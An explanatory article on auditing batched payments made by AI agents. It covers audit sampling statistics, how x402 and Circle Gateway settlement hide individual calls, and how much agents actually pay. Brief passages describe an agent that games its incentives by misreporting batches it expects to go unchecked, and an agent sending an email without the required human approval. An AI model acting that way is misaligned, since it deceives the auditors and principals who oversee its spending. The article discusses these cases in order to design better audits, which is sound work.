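# Auditing batched AI agent transactions by sampling, and checking summary records against the activity beneath them

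## What a batch record leaves out and what a sample can show

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts as well as writes. It calls other programs, buys data, and places and pays for orders. Many of these payments are tiny. Settling a one-cent payment by itself can cost more than a cent, so some payment systems for agents gather thousands of payments into a batch and settle or report them together. An auditor may then receive one line per batch, with a count and a total but no details of the individual payments.

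Auditors usually check only a sample of payments, even when they have access to all of them. The sampling standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a class of transactions, in order to evaluate some characteristic of the class. An auditor may accept some uncertainty when a full check would take more time and money than the risk of a wrong conclusion justifies. Otherwise, the auditor has to examine every item. Batching complicates sampling because the auditor has to start from a summary rather than from the items themselves.

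### An invented month

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 payments in one month, totaling $197,800. Nearly all the payments are for API calls, which are requests from one program to another for data or a service.

| Payment | Number | Price | Total | Share of payments | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | 980,000 | $0.01 | $9,800 | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Data purchases | 19,000 | $2 | $38,000 | 1.9% | 19.2% |
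| Orders | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 | 0.1% | 75.8% |
| All | 1,000,000 | | $197,800 | 100% | 100% |

The auditor receives the payments as 500 batch records of 2,000 payments each. One payment in a thousand is an order, and orders account for three quarters of the money. Real prices would be far less tidy, but this imbalance is deliberate.

A batch with the month's average mix holds 1,960 API calls, 38 data purchases and 2 orders. Its batch record contains only the number of payments (2,000) and their total ($395.60).

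### What an audit compares

Those two figures summarize 2,000 records, one for each payment. The records are meant to reflect the underlying activity, which is what the agents did, whether or not it was recorded. An auditor can compare the summary with the records, the records with the activity, and the activity with the rules the agents were supposed to follow. A good result on one of these comparisons is weak evidence about the others.

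Checking whether the summary matches the records takes only addition, and a computer can add up a million records in seconds, so an auditor who holds all the records has no need to sample. Sampling becomes useful here when the records are hard to fetch or the operator will release only some of them. Even when the totals match exactly, individual records can be wrong. If someone enters an order at $152 instead of $150 and a data purchase at $0 instead of $2, the batch still comes to 2,000 payments and $395.60.

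To check whether records match what happened, an auditor has to test two claims, which PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, lists as separate assertions: that recorded transactions occurred (occurrence), and that the records include all the transactions they should (completeness). Sampling from the list of records can reveal a payment that never took place or one with the wrong amount, but it can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. AS 2315 states this limit explicitly and calls for sampling from another source in which the omitted items would appear, such as shipping documents when the concern is that a company shipped goods without recording the sales. For agent payments, that source would be the sellers' invoices or the bank's statement. There are also other tests for missing records.

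A record's reliability also depends on who wrote it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) presents a test system for agents. The system takes all its evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate, including logs of every tool call and snapshots of the environment before and after a run, and none from the agents' own reports. An auditor of live payments seldom has that much control over the environment, but can at least prefer the seller's record to the agent's.

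An auditor can also check whether each action was permitted, since a payment can be real and correctly recorded but still forbidden. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it outside the firm, and requires a separate authorization server to hold the approval. The agent sends one such email after a confirmation in its chat window. The mail gateway's log confirms that the email went out, and the agent's own log matches it. But the authorization server holds no approval, so the email broke the policy even though the first two comparisons reveal no problem with it.

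Conversely, the PCAOB points out that a payment without evidence of the required approval may still have been properly authorized and recorded. The auditor has found a breakdown in the control, but the books may be correct.

A batch record is least useful for checking whether payments were permitted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. The paper calls this result "undecidable", as distinct from "comply" or "violate". A count and a total don't include the seller, any approval or the agent's name. Under a rule such as "orders above $100 need a person's approval", the batch record therefore leaves all 2,000 payments undecidable, and the auditor has to check the underlying records. Those may also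 lack the necessary detail. The paper gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the answer.

### Drawing the sample

Random selection means that chance, rather than anyone's judgment, decides which items the auditor checks. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, statistical sampling needs both random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the results. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* sets the condition that each unit have a known probability of selection. Without known probabilities, the auditor can't apply probability theory to the results. For the invented month, the auditor would number the payments from 1 to 1,000,000, have a computer draw 300 different numbers at random, and check those payments against the sellers'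 invoices.

Professional standards do not always require random selection. For tests of amounts, AS 2315 accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any conscious pattern, as one way to get a representative sample. That may be reasonable when the errors in a ledger are honest mistakes, but it is a poor idea when the party under audit can adapt. The audit scheduler in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, draws its checks at random because an agent that games its incentives and can predict the checks is effectively unchecked. If the auditor always opens the first batch of the day, such an agent can misreport the other batches without being caught. The auditor should also draw the sample after the records are final, since anyone who knows the 300 selected numbers early can alter the records of those 300 payments.

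### How often a random sample misses

Call a payment bad if a full check would find something wrong with it. Suppose the month contains k bad payments and the auditor draws a fraction f of all payments at random. Any one bad payment stays outside the sample with probability 1 − f. The same holds, very nearly, for each of the others, so the chance that the auditor misses every one of them is about

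(1 − f)^k

The short formula is not quite exact because the auditor draws without replacement, so each bad payment left out of the sample makes the next one slightly more likely to be included. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), written for election audits, gives the exact chance of a miss. With N payments, k of them bad, and a sample of n, it is the number of ways to choose n payments from the N − k good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all N. The short formula slightly overstates this chance, which is safer than understating it.

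A different question is what an auditor may conclude from a clean sample. Let p be the share of bad payments. Each random draw comes up good with probability 1 − p, and all n draws come up good with probability (1 − p)^n. Now ask how large p can be before a clean sample becomes a surprise, taking "surprise" to mean a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean records, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad payments is about 1%. In the invented month, 1% is 10,000 payments.

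The 95% is the confidence level, which describes the sampling procedure. If 1% of the month's payments were bad, an auditor who drew 300 at random would get a clean sample only about one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the month is in order, because that chance would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

The PCAOB's own example of an acceptable result is consistent with the rule. It is a sample of 60 items with no deviations and a tolerable rate of 5%, and 3/60 is 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the rule to plan its experiments. To claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, it needs a few hundred runs without damage in each condition. The rule applies only to a clean sample. A single bad payment among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

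A report of zero failures is nearly worthless without a sample size. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report test results with few or no failures. It found that some of the reported counts were of tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so those counts can't be used directly as numbers of independent trials. A reader needs to know the count, the sampling rule, the behaviour under test and the error criterion, both for these results and for an operator's report of "no exceptions found" in a batch.

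Under Zhao's rules, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim such as "every payment had approval", while supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every payment and that each one had approval. Zhao leaves sampling aside, but a sample of 300 payments could contradict the claim by turning up one such exception. If the sample contained no exceptions, it would support only the weaker claim that at most about 1% of payments lacked approval.

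### The price of rarity

The number of records an auditor must check depends heavily on how few bad payments there are to find. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derive a formula that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator. For a chance c of catching at least one of k bad items among N, check

n = (N − (k − 1)/2) · (1 − (1 − c)^(1/k))

and round up. They prove that the answer is never too small, and for confidence levels up to 99.75% it exceeds the true minimum by at most three records. For the invented month and a 95% chance it gives:

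| Bad payments in the month | Share of all payments | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,990 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,512 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 58,154 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 258,865 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 |

At five minutes a record, 300 checks take 25 hours. The 58,154 checks needed when 50 payments are bad take 4,846 hours, more than two working years for one person. The last row doesn't require a formula, because a 95% chance of drawing one particular payment means drawing 95% of the payments.

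Auditors' frequent claim that population size hardly matters, a version of which appears in AS 2315, holds for a rate of bad payments but not for a fixed number of them. If the month doubled to 2,000,000 payments, 300 clean records would still put the limit on the rate near 1%, but catching one of 50 bad payments would take about 116,300 checks. As the agents' volume grows, a constant sample size gives the same percentage limit, but that percentage allows more and more bad payments.

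Sampling a fixed percentage works no better. Some American states, including California, have required audits of 1% of election precincts. Rivest objects that no such rule is justified in general, because a 1% sample has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad item only when there are roughly 300 or more of them. In the invented month, a 1% sample is 10,000 payments, but if 50 payments were bad, the auditor would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

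The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws payments individually. An auditor with batch records may instead draw a whole batch and check everything in it. Suppose that one misbehaving agent made all 50 bad payments and that they are all in one batch. An auditor who draws one batch of 2,000 payments at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding them. Drawing 2,000 payments at random from the whole month takes the same number of checks and gives about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. The formula still works for batches if each batch counts as one item. If one batch in 500 is bad, the auditor needs to draw 475 batches for a 95% chance of finding it.

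### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Everything so far concerns sampling risk, the possibility that an auditor who checks a sample reaches a different conclusion than they would by checking every item. The auditor may accept a population that is materially wrong or reject one that is fine. The PCAOB treats wrong rejection as mainly a matter of efficiency, since further checks would ordinarily correct it. Wrong acceptance is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look again.

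Nonsampling risk covers all the other ways to go wrong, and it remains even when the auditor examines every item. The PCAOB names two. The auditor may choose a procedure that cannot answer the question, such as asking customers to confirm recorded debts in the hope of revealing unrecorded ones. Or the auditor may look straight at a misstatement and fail to recognize it. (An amended version of the paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

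Aslam and colleagues assume that their check is always correct. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the bad payments they see, 300 apparently clean records provide about as much evidence as 150 properly checked ones, and the upper limit on the share of bad payments rises from 1% to 2%, or 20,000 payments. Checking more records would bring the limit back down. But if the reviewer can never recognize a certain kind of bad payment, such as an order to a fake seller with a perfect invoice, the limit for that kind is 100% at any sample size.

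Missing evidence is a more common problem. When an auditor testing a control cannot check a sampled item, the auditor would ordinarily count it as a deviation under AS 2315. If 6 of the 300 sampled payments have no approval field, the upper limit on the share of payments without proper approval rises to about 4%. Although this is harsh on an operator whose agents behaved well but whose logs were poor, replacing the six with other payments would reward the operator for losing records.

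### Estimating a rate, testing a total, finding a rare act

"How many payments should we check?" has no answer until someone says what the check is for.

To estimate a rate, such as the share of payments that went to the wrong seller, an auditor needs to take a simple random sample and decide how precise the estimate should be. If the true share is near 2%, a sample of about 3,000 payments will usually give an estimate within half a percentage point of it. Small and large payments count equally, which is right for measuring how often the agents err.

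The same sample is a poor test of the stated total of $197,800. A random sample of 300 payments contains 0.3 orders on average, and about 74% of such samples contain none, though orders make up three quarters of the money. Samples that do include an order may give worse results, because the auditor projects an error by dividing it by the fraction of items sampled. In the PCAOB's example, $3,000 of overstatement in 50 items out of 1,000 becomes $60,000. If the 300 payments include an order with a $50 overcharge, the projected error is $166,667 for a month worth $197,800, even if it is the only overcharge. The auditor does better to check all 1,000 orders, which leaves only $47,800 to sample, or to select payments in proportion to their dollar amounts.

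Finding a rare serious act is the hardest of these aims to achieve by random sampling. One order for something dangerous is a negligible share of a month's transactions and spending, but it may be the only one anyone cares about. Rivest concedes that an auditor who wants to know whether any fraud occurred must, in the worst case, test every item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related limit for safety tests of AI models. When the true rate of harm is below a certain boundary, which depends partly on the largest number of trials the tester can run, finding zero harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

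Some serious acts are easy to define. A program can compare the seller in all 1,000,000 records with a list of approved sellers and find every order to an unlisted one without sampling. The figure of 950,000 applies to acts that only a careful person would recognize as wrong.

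## Agent micropayments settled in batches

Searching a month of payments for unlisted sellers is easy only if every record names its seller. Two systems that now settle agents' payments in batches, x402 and Circle Gateway, leave public records that show totals but not individual calls. Both settle on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers keep jointly, and both usually pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar. Each blockchain transaction incurs a fee, called gas. Sharing that fee across a batch makes payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent practical, according to Circle's *How batched settlement works*.

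### x402 and the running total

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the x402 payment protocol in May 2025. To charge for a request, a web server answers it with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. In the basic version, each purchase becomes a separate transaction on the ledger. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) announced a version for agents that make thousands of small purchases.

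The agent first deposits money, say $1, into escrow held by a program on the ledger. This opens a channel between one buyer and one seller. A service called a facilitator submits the deposit transaction and pays the gas. The agent sends a voucher with its first request, a signed message that lets the seller take up to 2 cents from the channel. The voucher with the second request raises that limit to 4 cents, and the third raises it to 6. Each voucher covers everything so far, so the seller needs only the latest one. The seller's server checks the signature without consulting the ledger and answers the request immediately.

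The advertised price is a maximum, and the seller may charge less for a request that used less computing. The sample code in x402's *Batch Settlement* offers a weather report for up to a cent and charges half a cent. Later, the seller's software claims the latest vouchers from many channels in one transaction. With the sample settings, it makes a claim every minute and includes at most 100 vouchers in each. A separate transaction moves the claimed money to the seller, and idle channels return the remaining money to their buyers.

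Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of the escrow program, lists a voucher's only two fields: the channel's ID and the maximum the seller may claim. Here are two ways an agent could arrive at the same voucher in five calls.

| Call | Price in history A | Voucher limit in A | Price in history B | Voucher limit in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¢ | 2¢ | 1¢ | 1¢ |
| 2 | 2¢ | 4¢ | 1¢ | 2¢ |
| 3 | 2¢ | 6¢ | 1¢ | 3¢ |
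| 4 | 2¢ | 8¢ | 1¢ | 4¢ |
| 5 | 2¢ | 10¢ | 6¢ | 10¢ |

The final voucher is the same whether the agent bought five weather reports (history A) or four exchange rates and a stranger's home address (history B). It has the same channel and a limit of 10 cents, and a single 10-cent call would also have produced it.

The claim adds one more number, the amount the seller actually takes. According to Cantina, the program on the ledger checks that this amount is within the buyer's limit and that the running total never falls. It cannot check the metering, so if the five calls used 7 cents' worth of computing and the seller claims 10 cents, the claim goes through. To test the charges, an auditor needs the seller's usage log.

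Frequent claims give the auditor some detail, because the difference between two claims on a channel is a subtotal for the time between them. But x402's documentation advises sellers to decide how often to claim based on traffic and gas cost, so the level of detail depends on what the seller wants to spend on fees.

Even the total can mislead, because vouchers never expire. Cantina's review gives an example in which a buyer signs a voucher for $200, the seller claims $50, and the buyer withdraws the rest of the deposit. Later the buyer puts $100 into the same channel for an unrelated purpose. The old voucher still covers another $150, so the seller can take the whole new deposit without a new signature. The review lists this finding as acknowledged, not fixed.

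A purchase can also leave no trace on the ledger. In another of the review's examples, a buyer deposits $100, signs a voucher for $80, receives the service and immediately starts a withdrawal. If the seller is offline until the waiting period ends, the buyer gets back the full $100. The ledger shows only a deposit and a withdrawal, so an auditor who samples claims cannot select the $80 purchase.

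### Circle Gateway and the net balance

Circle, which issues USDC, runs Gateway differently. The buyer deposits USDC once and then signs a separate authorization for each payment, naming the seller and the amount. The seller passes the authorization to Gateway and serves the request right away. Gateway checks the signature, locks the buyer's money and credits the seller with a pending balance. Periodically it works out each participant's net change from the pending payments and applies all the changes in one ledger transaction.

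A program adds up the payments inside a hardware enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose owner cannot interfere with the program running in it. The enclave checks every authorization again and signs the result with a key that, Circle says, even its own staff cannot extract. The program on the ledger rejects any batch without a valid signature from the enclave. Amazon's hardware issues certificates that let outsiders check which code is running in the enclave.

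This is good evidence that a known program did the arithmetic, provided that the hardware is secure and the code is sound. It is weaker evidence about the inputs. If an authorization never reached the enclave, the net balances would still be correct for the payments it did receive. The seller could notice the missing credit only by comparing its balance with its own list of sales.

Netting then keeps most of what the enclave processed off the ledger. Suppose two agents sell data to each other. Agent A makes 1,000 one-cent calls to agent B and owes $10, while B makes 900 calls to A and owes $9. In the settled batch, A's balance falls by $1 and B's rises by $1, exactly as if A had made one $1 purchase. The ledger shows $1 for 1,900 calls and $19 of trade. With three agents, it can show nothing. If A pays B $10, B pays C $10 and C pays A $10 within one batch, every net change is zero.

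Errors cancel in the same way. If A and B had each overcharged the other by $2, the correct amounts would be $8 and $7, and the net would still be $1. An auditor therefore has to base the tolerable error on the $19 in gross payments and test the payments before netting.

### What the settled records prove

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the information a market needs once an agent can pay: who authorized the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct the action afterwards. The settled records contain little of this information. The "principal" in the last row is the person or company the agent acts for.

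| Question | x402 claim | Circle Gateway batch |
|---|---|---|
| How much money moved? | The total taken from each channel, within a limit the buyer signed | The net change in each balance |
| Who was paid? | The channel's one seller | Unclear if several participants traded |
| How many calls? | Not shown | Not shown |
| What did each call cost? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did the seller deliver? | Not shown | Not shown |
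| What was the purchase for? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did the principal permit it? | Only that a key signed the limit | Only that the enclave accepted signatures from the buyers' keys |

A signature from the agent's key is weak evidence that a person approved a purchase. x402 even lets a busy buyer delegate voucher signing to a separate key, so no person or main wallet has to take part. Proof of approval has to come from another source.

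Delivery is a separate problem, because a seller can redeem a valid voucher after returning an empty answer. *A402* (2026) proposes a payment channel that ties each payment to execution of the service and also settles in batches. That would help with sellers who never run the service, but a service can run and still return bad data.

### Who keeps the individual calls

An auditor who wants the calls behind an x402 total has to ask the seller or the buyer. The standard seller software keeps the latest voucher and the channel's state. x402's documentation recommends durable storage for live servers, but the stated reason is to keep sellers from losing unclaimed money in a restart. The buyer's software keeps its channel state only in memory by default. A seller may well keep request logs, but the documentation sets no retention period for them or for old vouchers.

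Circle is in a better position to help. According to its developer reference, sellers submit each payment to Gateway individually, so Circle receives every authorization before netting hides the individual payments. Those authorizations would make a usable sampling frame, since they give the buyer, seller and amount for each payment and come from a party the agent does not control. Circle's account of the batching process gives no retention period either, so an auditor should agree on access before the month begins.

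Suppose the 980,000 API calls in the invented month went through 100 x402 channels. The auditor could read 100 totals from the ledger, averaging $98 each, and confirm that they add up to $9,800. But the auditor could not draw a random sample of 300 calls without the sellers' logs.

Keeping all 980,000 vouchers would take only about 111 megabytes, since a voucher with an ordinary signature is about 113 bytes. The auditor could then see how the limit rose from call to call. But vouchers carry no serial number, so if a seller lost the 3-cent voucher in history B above, the third and fourth calls would look like a single 2-cent call. To guard against later deletions, the seller could build a hash tree over the entries when it makes the claim.

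One company has proposed a standard receipt for settled crypto payments that auditors could verify years later. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, argues that European rules already require operators to keep records of these payments. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 1 December 2026, and it is not part of x402. The receipt records the amount, the ledger, the time and a fingerprint of the payment record, which is useful only if somebody has kept the record itself.

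### Settling a random share of payments

An older idea avoids totals altogether. Rivest and Micali (2002), in *Micropayments Revisited*, have the bank settle a few randomly chosen payments at a multiple of their value and ignore the rest. (Rivest is the same cryptographer who later worked on the size of election audits.)

In their scheme, the buyer signs a check that is worth $10 if a number computed from it ends in 756, and nothing otherwise. One check in 1,000 wins, so each is worth one cent on average. The number is a hash, a scrambled value that anyone can recompute, of the seller's digital signature on the check. The buyer cannot predict that signature, and the seller cannot keep trying for a better one because the signing method gives only one result for each check. To collect, the seller shows the bank the check and the signature, and the bank repeats the calculation.

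Suppose agents make 1,000,000 one-cent payments and 1 in 100 settles at $1. The number of winning payments has a mean of

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

and a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

With $1 prizes, the expected total is $10,000, with a standard deviation of just under $100. About 95% of the time, the total is within $195 of the exact amount. With the original odds of 1 in 1,000 and a $10 prize, the bank would process a tenth as many payments, but the standard deviation would rise to $316.

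Small sellers face much larger swings. A seller with 1,000 one-cent sales can expect $10, with a standard deviation of $3.15. Buyers would face large swings too in the original scheme, where an unlucky buyer might owe $20 after two one-cent purchases. Rivest and Micali protect buyers by having them number their payments. If payment 250 wins and the buyer's previous winner was payment 130, the bank charges the buyer for the 120 payments since then, or $1.20. The seller still receives the fixed prize, and the bank covers the difference.

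An auditor can treat the winning checks as a random sample of payments, with proof of how they were randomly selected. By the rule of three, if 10,000 winning checks had no errors, the upper limit on bad payments would be 0.03%, or 300 in the month. The serial numbers also let the bank count each buyer's payments up to the latest winner, which an x402 total does not. A seller who hides a winning payment from the auditor gives up the dollar it pays.

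The sample is no longer random if the buyer and seller collude. A seller that shares its signing key can help the buyer search for winning checks, so the two could choose what the sample contains. The bank can watch for buyers whose checks win too often, and Rivest and Micali would make such buyers pay the full prize for each winning check, as in the basic scheme. Winning checks are also no better than other payment records as evidence of delivery or permission.

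*A survey of probabilistic micropayment schemes* traces the idea from 1996 to Peppercoin, a 2004 system based on Micali and Rivest's work, and finds that no implementation saw significant adoption. *Micropayments for Decentralized Currencies* criticizes the early schemes for all depending on a trusted third party. Circle Gateway also depends on one, but its buyers pay exact amounts.

### How much agents actually pay

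x402 handles many payments but little money. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 138.5 million transactions on Base, Coinbase's own ledger, by the end of September 2026. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) puts the total across all ledgers above 165 million transactions and $50 million. It also reports Chainalysis's finding that 87% of the payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents.

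Real purchases by agents may make up only a small share of these payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. Most were far below that average, so a few large payments must account for much of the money, as in the invented month.

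The researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. In 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. The researchers call these payments fictitious, and they made up 54% of the value. Another 63.8% of payments stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those may be harmless bookkeeping by a company that manages wallets for its customers, but they are not evidence of independent buyers. Genuine outside demand could be anywhere from $188,000, the amount shown to have reached a service the researchers could name, to $20.3 million. Anyone could generate the same number of payments for about $356,000 in gas, which the facilitators would pay.

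Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, reaches a similar conclusion for TRM Labs, another analysis company. He starts with $52.7 million across three ledgers and removes wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money remains, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) appears to come from agents. The range is wide because an agent and a scheduled script leave identical records. Hodge counts a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, which he concedes may exclude agents that use only one service.

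Figures from interested parties need more care. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* summarizes a study that Visa paid for, and Visa contributed to a protocol that competes with x402. It reports $15.0 million in x402 payments over 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, excluding suspected wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate volume. It describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but those two figures give an average of about 14 cents. The wash-trade filter comes from Artemis, a data company, and Four Pillars notes that its detailed logic is secret to stop projects from evading it. Outsiders therefore can't check which payments it removed. Totals also vary widely with the measure used. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares $24 million in reported volume with $3 million on the ledger and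 $1.6 million after the filter.

Batching will make such measurements harder. Ling and colleagues could recognize closed loops because each payment settled separately. Gateway's netting cancels out a closed loop within a batch. Under x402's batch scheme, the deposit can look like an ordinary payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that x402 payments leave the same trace on the ledger as any other USDC transfer made with the same type of signed authorization. Batch deposits typically use that type too. If an agent deposited $5 and made 500 one-cent calls, a count of such transfers would rise by only one.

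### A batch that a person can still stop

Some agents assemble batches of ordinary business payments, which raise fewer of these problems. Coupa sells software for managing company spending. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports Coupa's figures for an agent that groups approved invoices for payment. In its first five weeks of live use, the agent built 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. A person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.

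The average payment was about $8,400, and each payment has an invoice. At five minutes a payment, one person could check all 2,395 in about 200 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the invented month. The approval step also lets someone catch an error before the company loses money, whereas x402 and Gateway sellers deliver before settlement. But the average batch held 171 payments and $1.4 million, and an approver who checks only the total would miss the same offsetting errors as an auditor who has only the batch record.

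## Sampling by money in financial audits

An auditor who can't check every payment behind a total can concentrate on the payments that make up most of the money. In monetary-unit sampling, a common method in financial audits, the auditor draws individual dollars at random from the total and checks the whole payment that contains each one. A $150 order is therefore 75 times as likely to be selected as a $2 purchase, and 15,000 times as likely as a one-cent call.

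Auditors also call the method dollar-unit sampling. They usually evaluate the results with a formula called the Stringer bound. Derks, in the manual for a package of audit statistics, cites K. W. Stringer's 1963 paper for the American Statistical Association as the formula's source.

### Drawing 150 dollars

Suppose the auditor of the invented month will tolerate an error of 2%, or $3,956. By the rule of three, 150 correct dollars put the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong dollars at 3/150, which is also 2%. Auditors usually write this as an interval between selected dollars:

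interval = $3,956 / 3.0 ≈ $1,319

sample = $197,800 / $1,319 ≈ 150

The auditor picks a random starting point within the first $1,319, say $700, and goes down the list of payments with a running total. The payment that takes the total to or past $700 is the first in the sample, the one that takes it to or past $2,019 is the second, and so on every $1,319. At five minutes a payment, checking the sample takes 12.5 hours.

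The average contents of a sample depend heavily on how the auditor draws it:

| Payment | 300 drawn by count | 300 drawn by money | 150 drawn by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | 294.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Data purchases | 5.7 | 57.6 | 28.8 |
| Orders | 0.3 | 227.5 | 113.8 |

Drawing by money also stops a single order from distorting the estimate. In a sample of 300 drawn by count, a $50 overcharge on one order projected to $166,667. If the 300 are drawn by money instead, the order represents $659 of spending, so an overcharge of a third projects to about $220.

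The calculation does not use the number of payments. If the agents made ten times as many one-cent calls, the total would rise to $286,000, and an auditor who still tolerated an error of 2% of the total would still need to sample 150 payments. An auditor who kept the tolerable error at $3,956 would need to sample 217.

A fixed interval can go wrong when the list has a regular pattern, as XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026) warns. Payments made by software often have such patterns. In the invented month, 150 selections from 500 batches of equal value fall exactly three and a third batches apart. If every batch listed the same mix of payments in the same order, the auditor would check the same three positions 50 times each and miss errors anywhere else. Drawing each of the 150 dollars independently at random avoids this.

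The auditor can start with only the batch totals. The 500 totals show which batch contains each selected dollar, so the operator has to release the individual payments for at most 150 batches. Before using each list of payments, the auditor should check that it adds up to the batch total. Net balances can't replace these totals. If $19 of trade between two agents nets to $1, that trade has a nineteenth of its proper chance of selection, and a closed loop of payments that nets to zero has no chance of being selected.

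### A $1 error and a $5,110 limit

Suppose 149 of the 150 payments are correct, and the other is a data purchase recorded at $2 that should have cost $1. Its taint, the error divided by the recorded amount, is 50%.

The purchase stands for an interval of $1,319, so the best estimate of the month's error is half of that, or $659. Counting purchases gives a similar figure. The sample contains about 29 data purchases, and one bad purchase in 29 suggests about 660 among the month's 19,000, each wrong by $1.

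The upper limit also has to allow for an unlucky draw. With no errors in the sample, the limit is 3.0 intervals. One payment with a taint of 100% would raise it to 4.75. These factors come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing any number of rare events when their average number is known. If the average is 3.0, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. If it is about 4.75, there is a 5% chance of seeing one or none. For a taint of 50%, the Stringer bound adds half the step between the two factors:

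3.0 + 0.5 × (4.75 − 3.0) = 3.875

3.875 × $1,319 ≈ $5,110

This is above the tolerable $3,956, so the month fails.

When the sample contains several errors, the auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest and multiplies the largest by the first step (1.75), the next by the second step (1.55), and so on. If the sample also contained a $150 order that should have cost $120, its taint of 20% would add 0.2 × 1.55 intervals and raise the limit to about $5,519.

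The month's failure means that the sample has not shown the error to be below $3,956. It doesn't mean that the error is probably higher, since the best estimate is only a sixth of the tolerable error. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, a help page for audit software, wrongly tells users that an account is probably materially misstated when the upper limit exceeds the tolerable error.

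With a sample of 150, even one error fails the month, because the limit already equals the tolerable error when every payment is correct. If 3% of the data purchases carried a $1 overcharge, the whole month's error would be $570, but the auditor would draw at least one of those purchases, and fail the month, about 58% of the time. An auditor who expects a few errors should start with a larger sample. A sample of 194 payments can contain one taint of 50% and still pass.

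After a failure, the auditor can ask the operator to investigate or can extend the sample. XRB's standard also suggests looking for a feature that the errors share and then checking every item with that feature. For example, if the overcharge came from one seller, a program can list all the purchases from that seller. Even if the operator says the error was a one-off, the standard allows the auditor to leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest.

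Extending the sample gives a month with too much error a second chance to pass, which weakens the 95% confidence level unless the auditor planned for the extension. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes a test that lets the auditor check the result after every payment. In its simplest version, the auditor draws dollars independently and keeps a score that starts at 1. With a tolerable error of 2%, a payment with taint t multiplies the score by (1 − t)/0.98, so each correct payment raises it by about 2%. If the true error is 2% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can accept the month once the score reaches 20.

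Without errors, this takes 149 payments. The half-price purchase halves the score, which raises the total to 183. However, one payment with a taint of 100% would send the score to zero permanently. The test has a setting that reduces this effect, but the auditor has to choose it before the first draw.

### How cautious the Stringer bound is

Critics of the Stringer bound usually say it is too high. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, cite several simulation studies in which a bound with 95% nominal confidence covered the true error more than 95% of the time. One reason is that the bound starts at 3.0 intervals, which treats every undetected error as total, as if the agent had paid and received nothing. This is pessimistic in a month when the likely errors are partial overcharges.

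Pap and van Zuijlen had earlier proved that the bound is safe for large samples at the confidence levels auditors use. That guarantee does not extend to every sample size, confidence level and pattern of errors, and they mention a constructed case where the bound covers the true error less often than it should.

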